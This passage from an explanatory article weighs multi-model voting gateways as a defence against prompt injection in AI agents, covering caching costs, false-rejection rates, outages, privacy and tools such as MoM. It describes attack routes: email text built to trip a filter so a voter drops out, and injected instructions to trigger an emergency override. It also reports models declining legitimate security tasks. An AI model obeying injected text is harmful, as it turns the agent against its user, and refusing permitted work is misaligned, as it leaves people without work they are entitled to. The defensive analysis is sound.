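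Suppose 17,500 of the 20,000 tokens are already in each provider's cache, and the other 2,500 are a new tool result, about the length of an average web page by Anthropic's estimate. Opus costs $0.026, including the charge for storing the new text. Grok costs $0.017, and Mistral Medium, with the full 90% saving, costs $0.010. The whole round costs $0.053 instead of $0.167.

A voting gateway can reuse cached text because it only adds to the end of the shared history. But each provider has its own cache, and the gateway usually pays full price for the whole history when it calls a model it rarely polls. This reduces the saving from polling only for consequential calls, as a ten-step task shows. For simplicity, the figures assume that the history stays at 20,000 tokens and that each provider has already cached it when the task starts.

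| Arrangement | Cost of ten steps |
|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 alone, with caching | $0.26 |
| Opus 5.5 with caching, plus one uncached vote by the other two models | $0.34 |
| All three models at every step, with caching | $0.53 |
| All three models at every step, without caching | $1.67 |

Polling for one consequential call adds about 30% to the cost of running Opus alone, while polling at every step doubles it. For most users, eight cents is little to pay to have two more models check a $480 payment. The larger drawback of selective polling, described earlier, is that the lead model chooses what the others read.

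### When honest models don't match

A false rejection occurs when the gateway blocks a legitimate tool call. Even a low rate of false rejections matters in a long task, because any vote can produce one. If honest models reach a quorum on 95% of steps, and the steps are independent, the probability that all ten steps of a task pass is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

| Share of votes that reach a quorum | Tasks with 3 votes that pass without a block | 10 votes | 20 votes |
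|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 86% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 97% | 90% | 82% |
| 99.5% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

If every call goes to a vote, the models have to match 99.5% of the time for 95% of ten-step tasks to finish without a block. If selective polling sends only one of the ten calls to a vote, a match rate of 95% is enough.

Assuming independent steps is probably too pessimistic. Disagreements are likely to cluster in vague requests, and for a given average match rate, clustering means that fewer tasks are blocked. At the extreme, if the models always agreed on 95% of tasks and never agreed on the other 5%, only that 5% would be blocked. Retrying those tasks would be unlikely to help, however, because the requests would still be ambiguous.

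The 95% figure is only an illustration. The closest data on mixed panels come from Patel and colleagues, who had small models from three developers vote on steps in business tasks. About 11% of votes were contested, for example split three to two. The rate was 8% for financial documents, 12% for customer support and 14% for contracts. The system grouped answers by meaning, so an exact comparison would have produced more disagreement.

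A contested vote can still let an action through. With a quorum of 3 of 5, a gateway would accept a three-to-two split, but with 4 of 5 it would block the action. If such blocks occurred on 11% of steps, only 31% of ten-step tasks would finish without one. Patel and colleagues instead collected up to eight more answers when a vote was contested, which they say raised the cost by about 18%. Under prompt injection, collecting more answers would carry the same risk as repeated retries.

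The rate of contested votes also casts doubt on the paper's theory. If five voters each erred independently 5% of the time, as assumed in the paper's reliability calculation, at least two would err on only 2.3% of steps, but votes were contested almost five times as often. Either the models made more mistakes than assumed, or their mistakes coincided, or many steps had more than one defensible answer.

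Panel review also blocks some legitimate calls. The mixed panel tested by He and Yu rejected 3.1% of safe changes. At that rate, a task with ten safe changes under review would have about a 27% chance of at least one false rejection, if the rejections were independent. Even a panel that only has to say yes or no therefore interrupts long tasks fairly often when every step is a consequential change.

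Somebody has to spend time on each blocked call. For a comparison with human review, He and Yu assumed a median wait of 12 minutes but didn't measure it. If an office's assistant runs 50 ten-step tasks a day with a match rate of 95%, staff would have to resolve about 25 blocked calls a day, nearly all of them harmless. That workload encourages careless approvals, so a high rate of false rejections weakens the defence as well as slowing the work.

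### Outages and refusals

Voting can make an agent more or less reliable, depending on the quorum. Suppose each provider is available 99% of the time and outages are independent. A single model would then be down for about 88 hours a year. At least two of three models would be available 99.97% of the time, so a 2 of 3 gateway would be down for less than three hours a year. All three would be available only 97.0% of the time, so a 3 of 3 gateway would be down for about 260 hours a year.

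The 2 of 3 gateway still works during one provider's outage, but the two remaining models must then agree on every action, so false rejections become more common. Outages may also coincide. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all resell Claude on their cloud platforms, and an operator that buys every model on its panel through one of these platforms gets a single bill, but one outage there could disable the whole panel.

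Some models decline certain kinds of work. In cybersecurity tests reported by Tom's Hardware, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 declined some tasks and scored 0% and 1% on one of the three tests, while Grok 4.7 scored 74%. If a security team used Astra and Opus on a three-model panel, legitimate calls might never reach a quorum.

An attacker could exploit such refusals by filling an email with text that trips a provider's content filter. The filtered model would cast no vote, and the operator might still have to pay for the request. On one of its interfaces, SpaceXSI charges $0.05 for a request that it rejects before generating a reply, which is more than Grok's ordinary vote costs in the example above.

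He and Yu recommend an emergency procedure that lets a person act when no quorum can form. They want it to require strong authentication, limit how often anyone can use it and leave a record for later review. The agent must have no access to it, or an attacker could inject an instruction to declare an emergency.

### Sending private data to several companies

Sending the inbox to three models gives three companies a copy of the user's emails, and a leak at any one of them is enough to expose the data. If each company had an independent 1% chance of a leak in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 3%.

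Panel review can disclose less, since the designer decides what the reviewers see. In the system by He and Yu, reviewers have no direct network connection, and a filter removes credentials, internal network addresses and other sensitive strings from their requests to outside providers. A gateway for household payments could similarly replace each account number with a placeholder and restore the real number after the vote. The emails would still contain private information, and heavy redaction could remove the details that show an invoice is false.

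Operators can also pay to control where the processing happens. Anthropic and SpaceXSI both charge 10% more to keep it in the United States. Mistral sells regional controls in a package with premium support and higher usage limits, at 75% above list price. All three companies would still receive the data. If Mistral's package covers Mistral Medium, the surcharges would raise the cost of the uncached round from $0.167 to about $0.21.

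The operator could instead run open models on its own machines and send no emails to outside providers. The hardware is expensive, since the smallest model in the comparison by Tom's Hardware has 320 billion parameters. A compromise is to run two open models in-house and buy access to one closed model, so that only one provider receives the emails.

### Tools that already consult several models

Developers have built several products that consult a panel of models, mainly to get better answers. Mozilla.ai's *The Star Chamber* reviews code and comments on design questions. Each model returns its criticisms in a fixed format that gives the location, category and severity. The tool groups the criticisms by whether they were raised by all the models, at least two or only one. The sample configuration sets the threshold for consensus at two models. It also sets a time limit of 60 seconds, which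 is far longer than most users would wait for each step of an agent's task.

The tool targets code quality, not prompt injection, and it blocks nothing. Its developer argues that making its advice binding would "slow development to a crawl" and give the models' opinions false authority. When the tool runs automatically, it consults the panel only on significant design decisions. In the same project, automatic validators block code that breaks firm rules, such as a ban on committing passwords. This division between rules and votes resembles the one proposed above for payments.

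The developer also found that the most valuable comment sometimes came from only one model, and a quorum rule would discard it. These are one developer's impressions, and the blog post gives no error rates.

Perplexity's Model Council, launched in February 2026, answers research questions. According to *The Star Chamber*, it sends each question to Claude, GPT and Gemini, and another model combines the answers and points out where they differ.

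In *MoM* ("Mixture of Models"), an open-source gateway between an agent and several models, one model, the synthesizer, reads the replies and alone decides on any tool call. *MoM* has a quorum, as a voting gateway would, but it is the number of models that must reply, whether or not they agree. To save money, *MoM* sends the result of a tool call straight to the synthesizer without consulting the panel again. If that result is an email containing an injection, only the synthesizer reads it before the next call, whereas a defence against indirect injection would need the other models to check it too.

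AskBaily's two-of-three rule comes closer to the design, but it is still panel review, and the evidence for it is the company's own description.
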